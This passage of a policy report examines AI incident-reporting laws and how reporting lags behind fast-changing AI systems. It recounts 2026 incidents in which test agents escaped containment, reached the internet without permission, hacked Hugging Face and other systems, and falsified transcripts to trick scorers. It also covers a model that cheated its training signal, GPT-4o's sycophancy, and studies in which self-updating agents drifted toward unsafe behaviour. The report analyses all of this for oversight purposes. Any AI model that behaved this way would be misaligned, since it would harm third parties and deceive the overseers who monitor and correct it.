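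SB 243 requires operators to have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including a notice that refers users at risk to crisis services. From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, without identifying users.

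This fills part of the gap in coverage, but it does not create incident reporting. The operator does not have to report a death, or say what its chatbot told the person who died, which model was involved or what had recently changed. If a user died in January 2027, the operator's next annual figures might include the referrals that person received, but they would not show that the person had died.

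The number of referrals is also hard to interpret. It could rise because more users are in distress, because the operator has become better at detecting distress, or because the product has more users. An operator whose safeguards had stopped working might report fewer referrals and appear to have a safer product.

OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If those messages counted as crisis referrals, they would have added more than 100 to the company's annual total, and the state would have had no way to tell them apart from referrals that worked.

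New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law does not require operators to report referrals or deaths, so a lawsuit like the Raines' is still the most likely way for either state to learn what a chatbot said before somebody died.

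## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show about the reporting duties?

The chatbot cases could test the reporting duties only in hindsight, but a series of incidents in 2026 tested them in practice. These incidents involved AI agents, which use software tools on their own to carry out long tasks. The best documented is the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. By then SB 53 had been in force for six months, and the EU's duties for models with systemic risk for almost a year.

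Most of the systems involved were being tested inside the companies that built them, so these incidents provide little evidence about how products change after release. They do show how well reporting works, including whether a developer notices that its system is doing damage elsewhere, how soon anyone else hears of it, and whether the law makes a difference.

An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also took part, but without its usual safeguards. OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during such tests can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. If OpenAI's own figure is right, customers were in less danger than the attack suggests, but a model's behavior also depends heavily on the setup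 around it.

### Nine weeks of warning signs

According to the technical report, the first irregular activity dates from 8 May. An agent in a training run needed files on the internet that it could not reach. It tried to get online through a server that supplied agents with software packages, and failed. Within a week, other agents were leaving notes for one another on that server, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, some agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and going online without permission, but the server stayed in use for almost six more weeks.

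On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, gained administrator rights over the server. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and found that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed the server, and a second alert followed on 5 July. This time OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or why it mattered. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet.

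Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. The delay may also have made the later behaviour worse. OpenAI trained the research model while the first message board and the route to the internet were available. It later found that agents' unauthorised sharing of data had risen sharply during one of the training runs behind that model. If someone had acted on what the internal team saw in May, the model might have learned less of this behaviour.

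### The victim noticed first

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the next few days in detail. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a new board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They were looking for information about how the test was scored so they could trick the scorer into passing them.

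Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code inside Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it said it had already told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

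OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried that the attack might have affected its data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's infrastructure led to a new investigation. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced its models' involvement on 21 July.

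OpenAI made the connection nine days after the attack began, and it did so because the agents had also been attacking its infrastructure. If they had not, the discovery might have depended on Hugging Face, which had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

Stopping the agents also took time. OpenAI began shutting down the test on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It found and shut down another version from the same model family on 29 July.

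### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI and METR published their reports on 26 August. The reports are 37 and 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the public has far more detail about this attack than about most cyberattacks. But OpenAI decided what the outside investigators could examine.

Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. The company limited them to events from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they reviewed were from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the events of May, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says these redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise,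 and that OpenAI was forthcoming when METR asked for more data. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit it valued at about $400,000.

METR could therefore describe what the agents did, but it could not investigate why OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that there was still "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". This would matter legally if the event were reportable, because SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident.

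### "Did not meet the threshold"

At a California legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The office was clearly right about three of the four kinds of incident in SB 53. Nobody stole OpenAI's model weights, there was no catastrophe on the scale the Act requires, and nobody is known to have died or been injured. The attack was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, since hundreds of agents left a closed environment and broke into another company, but SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. By contrast, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an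 entry in an automated news monitor whose labels are not official OECD views, classifies the event as an AI incident.

The remaining criterion, deceiving the developer, is harder to judge. METR found that agents did extensive research into editing or deleting the records of their own actions. They worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale.

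For this to be reportable, the agents must have been deceiving OpenAI in order to undermine its controls or monitoring. OpenAI says the agents tried to mislead its automated graders, but that there was little evidence they tried to mislead human reviewers. It adds that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. It is unclear how this fits with METR's finding, and METR's investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and were not asked to check its claims. In any case, the distinction between people and software seems weak as a legal defence. A company that runs tens of thousands of agents has to rely on software to check most of their work, so the limb would cover very little if deceiving software did not count.

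A better defence is that a test scorer is meant to measure performance, not to control or monitor the agent. The agents falsified records because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts for signs of cheating. That check would have been a kind of monitoring, but METR understands that OpenAI never implemented it.

SB 53 also excludes deception during evaluations designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed this evaluation to measure hacking.

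The office's reading is strongest on the last condition, that the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Falsifying a few commands to pass a test is, on its own, weak evidence of that. The argument for a report is stronger if the deception is considered together with the attack. The agents were carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight and had evaded their developer's control, and the Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes both kinds of conduct. In its own report, OpenAI calls the abilities the agents showed "a critical shift in the security landscape".

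The office's conclusion is defensible, but the fourth part of the definition deserved more attention than the office gave it in its public statements. Snow also spoke 16 days before METR published its finding about the transcripts. The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition, so they would not have led to a report either.

### What OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI did tell the European Commission about the attack. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official as saying, at the end of July, that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public. OpenAI therefore informed the Commission within about a day of discovering its incident. If this briefing counts as an initial report, OpenAI comfortably met the Code of Practice's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches.

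News outlets disagree about which incident OpenAI formally reported to the AI Office. ABC Color and TNW connected the report to the German wiki, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack and not the wiki. In his published remarks, the spokesman confirmed only that OpenAI had filed an incident report, and he declined to say when it arrived. Euractiv's account is more specific and seems more likely to be right.

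Whether the AI Act required a report is also disputed. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. Küsters therefore concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The regulatory news service MLex (2026) says it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems.

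*After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, from DIGITAL SME, an association of smaller European technology companies, makes a simpler argument for a duty to report. GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe, so its provider had to report serious incidents involving it. Sol played a smaller but not trivial part in the attack. According to OpenAI, one Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face production server and another copied part of a private dataset into a public one.

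Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. For example, an attack carried out entirely by an unreleased model might not be reportable, because the argument about Sol would not apply. It would be strange if the duty to report depended on whether a less capable model was also involved.

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their incidents. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. The investigation may therefore settle how far the testing exemption extends.

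### Other incidents

Independent researchers discovered two of OpenAI's other incidents. The first involved the German wiki, a site for software developers. ABC Color reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used it as a message board from 11 May to 2 July. Four security researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, some of which also tested the site for security flaws. The public learned of the incident in early September.

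A week later, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information. It said it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be taking a fairly narrow view of what counts as a serious incident.

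Of the governments known to be affected, Australia's may have waited longest to be told. On 18 June OpenAI's agents gained access to a system belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days later. SB 53 did not require it to notify anyone, because unauthorised access to health records is not in itself a critical safety incident.

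Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The misconfigured tests began in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Commission learned of the incidents before the public did, but the officials' comments do not show whether Anthropic filed a formal report.

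In its July coverage of the Hugging Face attack, KQED warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and several other developers did not mean they had had no similar incidents. Meta soon disclosed that its own agents had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta known by late August had triggered California's SB 53.

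The intervals below run from the start of each incident. "Disputed" means the answer depends on how the Act's testing exemption and its definition of a serious incident apply.

| Event | Who detected it | Days to disclosure | Did a law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 5 by Hugging Face, 10 by OpenAI | California: no, according to the state. EU: disputed, but OpenAI reported it |
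| German wiki, from 11 May | Outside researchers | About 116 | California: no. EU: disputed, and OpenAI reportedly did not report it |
| RubyGems, May | Outside researchers | Between about 100 and 130 | California: apparently not. EU: disputed, and OpenAI had not reported it by mid-September |
| Australian Medicare, 18 June | OpenAI learned of it in August | 84, to the Australian government | California: no. EU: disputed |
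| Anthropic's three breaches, in tests going back to April | Anthropic | Up to about 120 | California: no. EU: disputed, but Anthropic informed the Commission |

The Hugging Face attack has by far the shortest interval, and it is the only case in the table where the victim is known to have detected the intruders during the attack. The other incidents took nearly three months or longer to become public. The table also excludes any incidents that nobody has discovered.

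Since September OpenAI has disclosed more incidents itself. Euractiv reports that the company published further examples of unexpected behaviour that month and a new internal framework for reporting such cases faster. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, a company review found that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the US Census Bureau.

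### OpenAI's request to change SB 53

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company's leaders had opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

The proposal quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose its confidential information. Because of the word "could", the requirement would cover hazards as well as completed break-ins. SB 53 does not currently require monitoring.

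This wording clearly fits the Hugging Face attack and would probably fit the Medicare case. It fits the wiki case much less well, since the agents mostly wrote on pages that anyone could edit. It would also leave out the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure, because OpenAI is not a third party. The server compromise of 26 June was internal too, so it would count only if people read "could" broadly. Yet a report then might have brought outside scrutiny two weeks before the attack. The quoted passage also covers only monitoring, so the legislature would still have to specify what developers must report and when.

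### California's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* gives two legal grounds for the suit, public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither ground depends on whether OpenAI should have filed a report under SB 53.

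California alleges that OpenAI told the public it was testing its models under strict controls while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the complaint also describes unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. This may refer to the Medicare case. The state wants financial penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices.

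KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that, according to the state, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. The state says this is more than either OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and heavily limited accounts of selected incidents.

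OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He added that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to. No court has yet tested the state's allegations.

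The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI and the state count as losing control. It could include dozens of brief, harmless visits to off-limits websites, or several attacks as serious as the one on Hugging Face. The state says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about these incidents. SB 53 does little to help the state get those answers, because the law's definition leaves out most losses of control in testing.

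## Is reporting fast enough for the pace of change?

Legal reporting deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days, but most of the agent incidents of 2026 took nearly three months or longer to become public. Tighter deadlines would probably have changed little, because a deadline covers only a small part of the time between a fault appearing and someone correcting it.

The pharmacy assistant from the earlier example shows where the rest of the time goes. Suppose it gains its ordering tool on 15 May, with the false note about two tablets a day already stored. The customer falls ill on 2 July. Her doctor notices the wrong dose on 6 July, and the pharmacy chain traces it to the stored note on 3 August. If a 15-day limit applies and the chain uses all of it, the authority receives a report on 18 August. The chain clears the bad notes from every account a week later.

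| Part of the lag | Runs from | Runs to | Days in the pharmacy case | Legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm lag | The hazard arises | First harm | 48 | None |
| Notice lag | First harm | Somebody notices the harm | 4 | None |
| Attribution lag | Notice | Somebody links the harm to the AI system | 28 | None in California, disputed in the EU |
| Reporting lag | Attribution | An authority receives a report | 15 | 24 hours to 15 days |
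| Correction lag | The report | The fault is gone from every copy in use | 7 | None in California. In the EU, the authority must take measures within 7 days |

The chain met its deadline, but the fault was live for 102 days and the deadline covered only 15 of them. Detection lag, the time before someone who can act on a hazard learns of it, accounted for 80 days.

The deadlines cover so little because they start only when a company becomes aware of an incident (under the AI Act) or discovers it (under SB 53).

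EU law does put some time pressure on the other parts. According to Taylor Wessing, the Commission's draft guidance says a deployer that identifies a serious incident should tell the provider within 24 hours, but the deployer has to identify it first. The 15-day limit may also cover attribution, depending on how regulators read "aware". The authority's seven-day limit for taking measures and the Code of Practice's dates for follow-up reports don't require a finished fix, so an incident could take a year to resolve without anyone missing a deadline.

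Taking a long time to notice an incident also slows the later stages. According to act legal's account of the Commission's reasoning, the signs leading up to a serious incident are often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a provider learns of it. The Commission therefore wants providers to keep records before anything goes wrong.

The timeline of the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents divides up much like that of the invented case. OpenAI shut down the last related version of the model 82 days after the first known irregular activity, and reporting to the European Commission took about one of those days.

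### How quickly a released system can change

An update to an online product can reach every user within a day or two, and some companies release updates much more often than the reporting deadlines allow for. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on data from live use and describes producing "a new checkpoint every five hours". A checkpoint is a saved version of a model. Daily Dose of Data Science, an online course, dates Cursor's description to March 2026 and explains that each improved checkpoint can go straight to users. At that rate, Cursor could release up to 72 versions during a 15-day reporting period.

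According to a summary on daily.dev, this training made the model's edits 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in users' code and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 per cent. The model also learned to cheat by making broken tool calls, which spared it a bad score, and by asking needless questions to put off edits. Neither habit is dangerous, but both came from ordinary use of a live product.

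An assistant's memory changes with every session, so two customers who start with identical copies on Monday may have noticeably different ones by Friday. New models come out less often, though leading developers sometimes release them only weeks apart.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is a real example of a bad change with known dates for its release and reversal. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

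OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. People often like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

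Before the rollout, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy and had no launch test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

OpenAI trusted the user trial over its testers, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so a model that had learned to please people would score well even if its answers had become worse.

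The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained, and VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model was supporting "outright delusions and destructive ideas". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, and ChatGPT celebrated hunger.

By Sunday OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own data that the update had gone wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Free users had the old version back by Tuesday 29 April, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder (2025).

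OpenAI took three days from the start of the rollout to recognise the problem and five to reverse the update. Even so, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so hundreds of millions may have used the faulty version. No reporting duty played any part in the reversal. A 15-day limit starting on the Sunday would have made the report due on 12 May, almost two weeks after the old version returned.

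Real cases are unlikely to be much more favourable to monitoring than this one. The fault appeared for a huge number of people at once, and they could recognise it without expertise. An update that made the model worse only in long, private conversations about despair would have produced far fewer public complaints. Even here, outsiders had less reason to suspect a change because OpenAI had not announced the update in advance and put little about it in the release notes. The earliest warning came from the expert testers before release, and OpenAI could have avoided all five days by acting on it.

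### Measurements of change through memory and self-improvement

Developers know when they release an update, but changes through memory or self-improvement have no release date. Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure how quickly such changes alter what an agent does. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" to mean that an agent's attempts to improve itself lead to undesirable or harmful behaviour.

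In one experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds on ordinary software problems and summarised what had worked. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests to write harmful code at the start, but only 54.4 per cent when it had its own summaries available. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The model was the same throughout, and none of the software problems involved anything harmful.

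Another experiment ran a customer service agent through 100 simulated rounds and tested it every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Each check used only ten questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a reviewer who checked the agent at round 50 would have seen no sign of trouble. When Shao and colleagues had models retrain themselves instead, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps.

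*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drift in mathematics. Agents could use a coding tool, which cost more but was more accurate, or reason without it. The researchers gave them easy problems that didn't need the tool, kept a record of the results in the agents' instructions, and then set hard problems. In a model trained to use the tool when appropriate, tool use on the hard problems fell from 57.3 to 17.2 per cent over five rounds, and accuracy fell from 59.2 to 45.2 per cent.

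The same model without this extra training started lower, at 54.8 per cent, but fell only to 50.3 per cent. A tester comparing the two before release would have chosen the trained model, but by the fifth round it was less accurate than the other.

Longer periods are harder to study because the work changes. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on a real Enron mailbox from the months before the energy company collapsed. Privacy breaches and other violations accumulated whether or not the agent had a memory, partly because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

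To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers simulated two offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, with about 4,000 interactions each. After every 200 interactions, they froze the agent's memory, asked the same 40 questions, and compared the answers with those of an agent without memory. Typical failures included giving one person's details to another or relying on outdated facts. The rate of failures caused by memory rose to about 30 to 50 per cent for designs that searched widely through old material, but stayed at around 10 to 20 per cent for a design that used mainly recent material.

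An assistant that handles 50 messages a day would reach 200 interactions in four days and 750 by the end of a 15-day reporting period. Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose questions that had caused trouble in a trial run, so the failure rates do not measure how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

They also tested agents that work directly on a user's computer, such as OpenClaw, after adding up to 20,000 tokens (roughly 15,000 words) of routine notes to the agents' memory. As the notes grew, the agents exposed passwords and other credentials more often in all seven combinations of model and platform. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the smallest increase, so a stronger model may help. But no agent flagged what it was doing as unsafe, so a company that relied on its agents to report the problem would have received no warning.

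In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tested personal assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools. Each assistant did five ordinary tasks, updating itself along the way, and then took five safety tests. The updated assistants failed 43.9 per cent of the tests, while copies that had not updated themselves failed none. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because the researchers had searched for tests that the unchanged copy would pass and the updated one would fail. Across all the candidate tests in that search, the updated assistants failed 32 per cent of attempts (1,105 of 3,435) and the unchanged ones failed 24 per cent (833).

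The updated assistants also completed more of the test tasks, 47.2 per cent compared with 35.7 per cent for the unchanged copies, so companies have a good commercial reason to let their products update in this way.

These experiments counted rounds, interactions or training steps, and none followed a commercial product over weeks of real use. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) makes a similar point, that research on memory risks in general does not establish how common the failures are in deployed systems. The experiments are good evidence that a handful of rounds can change an agent's behaviour, but how many days that takes depends on how heavily people use the agent.

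### How much can grow during the lag?

A simple formula gives a sense of scale. If something doubles every $D$ days, then over a lag of $L$ days it grows by a factor of

$$2^{L/D}.$$

Recent estimates suggest that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles roughly every 120 days. At that rate, it grows by about 9 per cent over a 15-day reporting period ($2^{15/120} \approx 1.09$), and by about 62 per cent over the 84 days between the breach of Australia's Medicare system and OpenAI's notice to the government ($2^{84/120} \approx 1.62$).

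The formula also gives an estimate of how much a shorter deadline could achieve. If a lag of 84 days includes a full 15 days for reporting, California's proposed 48-hour limit would shorten the lag to 71 days and reduce the growth from 62 to 51 per cent. Halving the lag would reduce the growth to 27 per cent, but most of the time saved would have to come from noticing and tracing harm sooner.

Published doubling times compare successive models, so these figures roughly estimate how far the newest models may have advanced while an authority waits to hear about an older one. They do not measure learning inside one deployed system. An assistant that runs on the same model for 84 days does not become 62 per cent more capable. The formula also assumes smooth growth, whereas the customer service agent that learned to hand out refunds was stable for 50 rounds and then changed abruptly.

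### When a developer cannot simply undo the change

Developers can reply that fast reporting matters less if they can reverse a bad change at once. OpenAI takes roughly this view in its account of the GPT-4o update, where it accepts that tests will sometimes lag behind what it learns from real use and promises to keep fixing problems quickly. The case partly supports this view, since the full rollback took only about 24 hours.

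But quick reversal shortens only the correction lag. In the pharmacy case, an instant fix would have saved seven days out of 102. Reversal also can't undo harm that has already happened, such as an assistant sending a patient's records to the wrong person.

Changes to a system's memory are often harder to reverse than an update because there may be no clean earlier version to restore. Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the order in which their AI office assistants received information and found that failures still generally rose with the amount stored. If accumulation is the main problem, deleting one bad note may not solve it. Restoring an old copy of the memory would also lose useful notes, and the company would need to know when the trouble began.

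Deliberate attacks make this worse. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that malicious content planted in an agent's memory can persist, spread and be hard to remove. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends that assistants store as little as possible, in a form that people can review and revoke. That would make changes easier to reverse, but it would sacrifice some of the convenience that makes memory attractive.

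Attempts to repair a changed system without reverting to an earlier version have had limited success so far. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decisions, its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4. Extra safety training for a model that had retrained itself raised its safety test score only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, also below its original score.

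A stored old version can also become unsafe if the conditions around it change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite programs that check whether an agent has permission to act, usually to make the programs more efficient. One shortcut was to save the result of a check and repeat the check only when the user's access token changed. This passed all the original tests. The researchers then added a rule that allowed a permission to lapse without a change to the token. Under this rule, 22 of the 24 programs rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol were unsafe, while the slower originals still worked correctly.

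In a related experiment, software chose which saved program to run from their old test scores. It kept an unsafe program in 22 of 48 cases, even though a correct one was always available. When the researchers retested the saved programs under the new rule before the software chose, none of the 48 choices was unsafe on the main tests, although six failed a separate set.

A developer that rolls back a system therefore needs to retest the old version with the tools, rules and connections it will now have. If no saved version passes, Zhang and colleagues recommend pausing the system until one does. If the pharmacy chain paused its assistant, every customer would have to go back to the overloaded phone lines that led the chain to adopt it.

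## How much can developers see of their systems in use?

Most of the time before a fault is fixed is spent noticing it and tracing it to the AI system. Both depend on what the developer can see, which varies greatly with how people access the model. A developer may hold years of a user's conversations in its own chat app but know nothing about a copy of its open model running on someone else's server.

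### Chat apps, programming interfaces and downloaded models

Developers can see the most in consumer chat apps, because saved conversations are part of the product. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, chats stay in an account until the user deletes them, and OpenAI then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days unless it has to keep them longer for security or legal reasons. OpenAI may also keep a copy of a "temporary" chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

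Consumer versions of Claude follow a similar rule, but Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* lists much longer periods for some chats. If a user allows training, Anthropic may keep chats for up to five years in de-identified form. If its automated safety systems flag a chat, it keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. That is long enough to compare one year with the next, but flagged chats are a poor sample for finding new faults because they contain only what the safety systems already detect. An answer that omits advice to see a pharmacist would probably never be flagged.

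An integrator such as the pharmacy chain usually reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets its software send text to the model and receive an answer. OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse, and keeps them longer if the law requires it or if this is needed to protect its services or other people from harm. The logs can include prompts, answers and the results of automated checks. Google keeps Gemini API logs for 55 days and allows authorised employees to assess flagged content, according to its *Abuse monitoring*.

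How long Anthropic keeps conversations is less clear. Its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says Anthropic will delete API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with some exceptions. Its *API and data retention* says the company does not retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. Both can be true, since immediate deletion also meets a 30-day limit, but a customer can't tell from them whether yesterday's conversations still exist.

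Thirty days is short compared with the lags in real incidents. In the pharmacy case, a 30-day log of the bad order would have expired a few days before the chain traced the fault on 3 August. By then, the log of the April conversation that produced the false note would have been gone for two months.

When a developer releases a model's weights openly, it receives none of this information, and anyone who runs a copy can fine-tune it or remove its safeguards. The developer can count downloads, read public complaints and test modified copies that people upload. A cloud company that hosts the model may keep logs, but the developer has no automatic right to see them. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to open-weight models with systemic risk, so a developer could have to report incidents that it can learn about only from users, researchers or the news.

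The table compares these arrangements with a zero-data-retention contract, under which the developer does not store a customer's inputs and outputs after processing them.

| Arrangement | What the developer stores | For how long | Who may read it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat app | Chats, files, feedback and safety scores | ChatGPT and Claude: until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days. Longer for some Claude data | Automated systems, and human reviewers in some cases | Running the product, safety, and training if the user's settings allow it |
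| Ordinary API | Prompts, answers and results of automated checks | OpenAI: 30 days. Google: 55 days. Anthropic: up to 30 days, or 2 years if flagged | Automated systems, and authorised staff for flagged content | Mainly enforcing usage rules |
| Zero data retention | No prompts or answers, with exceptions for some features and flagged material | Not kept. Anthropic may keep flagged content for 2 years | Nobody after processing, apart from the exceptions | Exceptions serve legal duties and enforcement |
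| Open weights | Nothing from use | Not applicable | Only whoever runs or hosts the copy | Whatever that person or company decides |

### How zero data retention works

The pharmacy chain's software sends each customer message with the earlier conversation, the standing instructions and any notes the assistant needs, because the model retains nothing between requests. While the developer's servers hold the text, automated classifiers can check the message and the answer for signs of misuse, and the developer can block either. The servers then return the answer, and the developer discards the text.

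When OpenAI's automated systems identify a risk, the company receives a signal about the type of activity involved, but not the conversation itself. OpenAI also scans images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for manual review, even under a zero-retention contract.

Anthropic's version of these contracts does not cover features that need storage, such as uploaded files and hosted agents, but its API does not stop zero-retention customers from using them. It does cover Anthropic's memory tool, because the customer stores the notes. The pharmacy assistant could therefore keep accumulating notes and changing its behaviour while the only lasting record of the change was on the chain's servers.

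Slow changes are the hardest to see under this arrangement. Suppose the assistant recommends checking with a pharmacist in 90 per cent of its answers about doses in February and in 40 per cent by June. A single answer without the advice looks normal, since a tenth of answers lacked it even in February. Someone would have to compare many answers from both months to find the fault, and by June the developer doesn't have the answers from either month.

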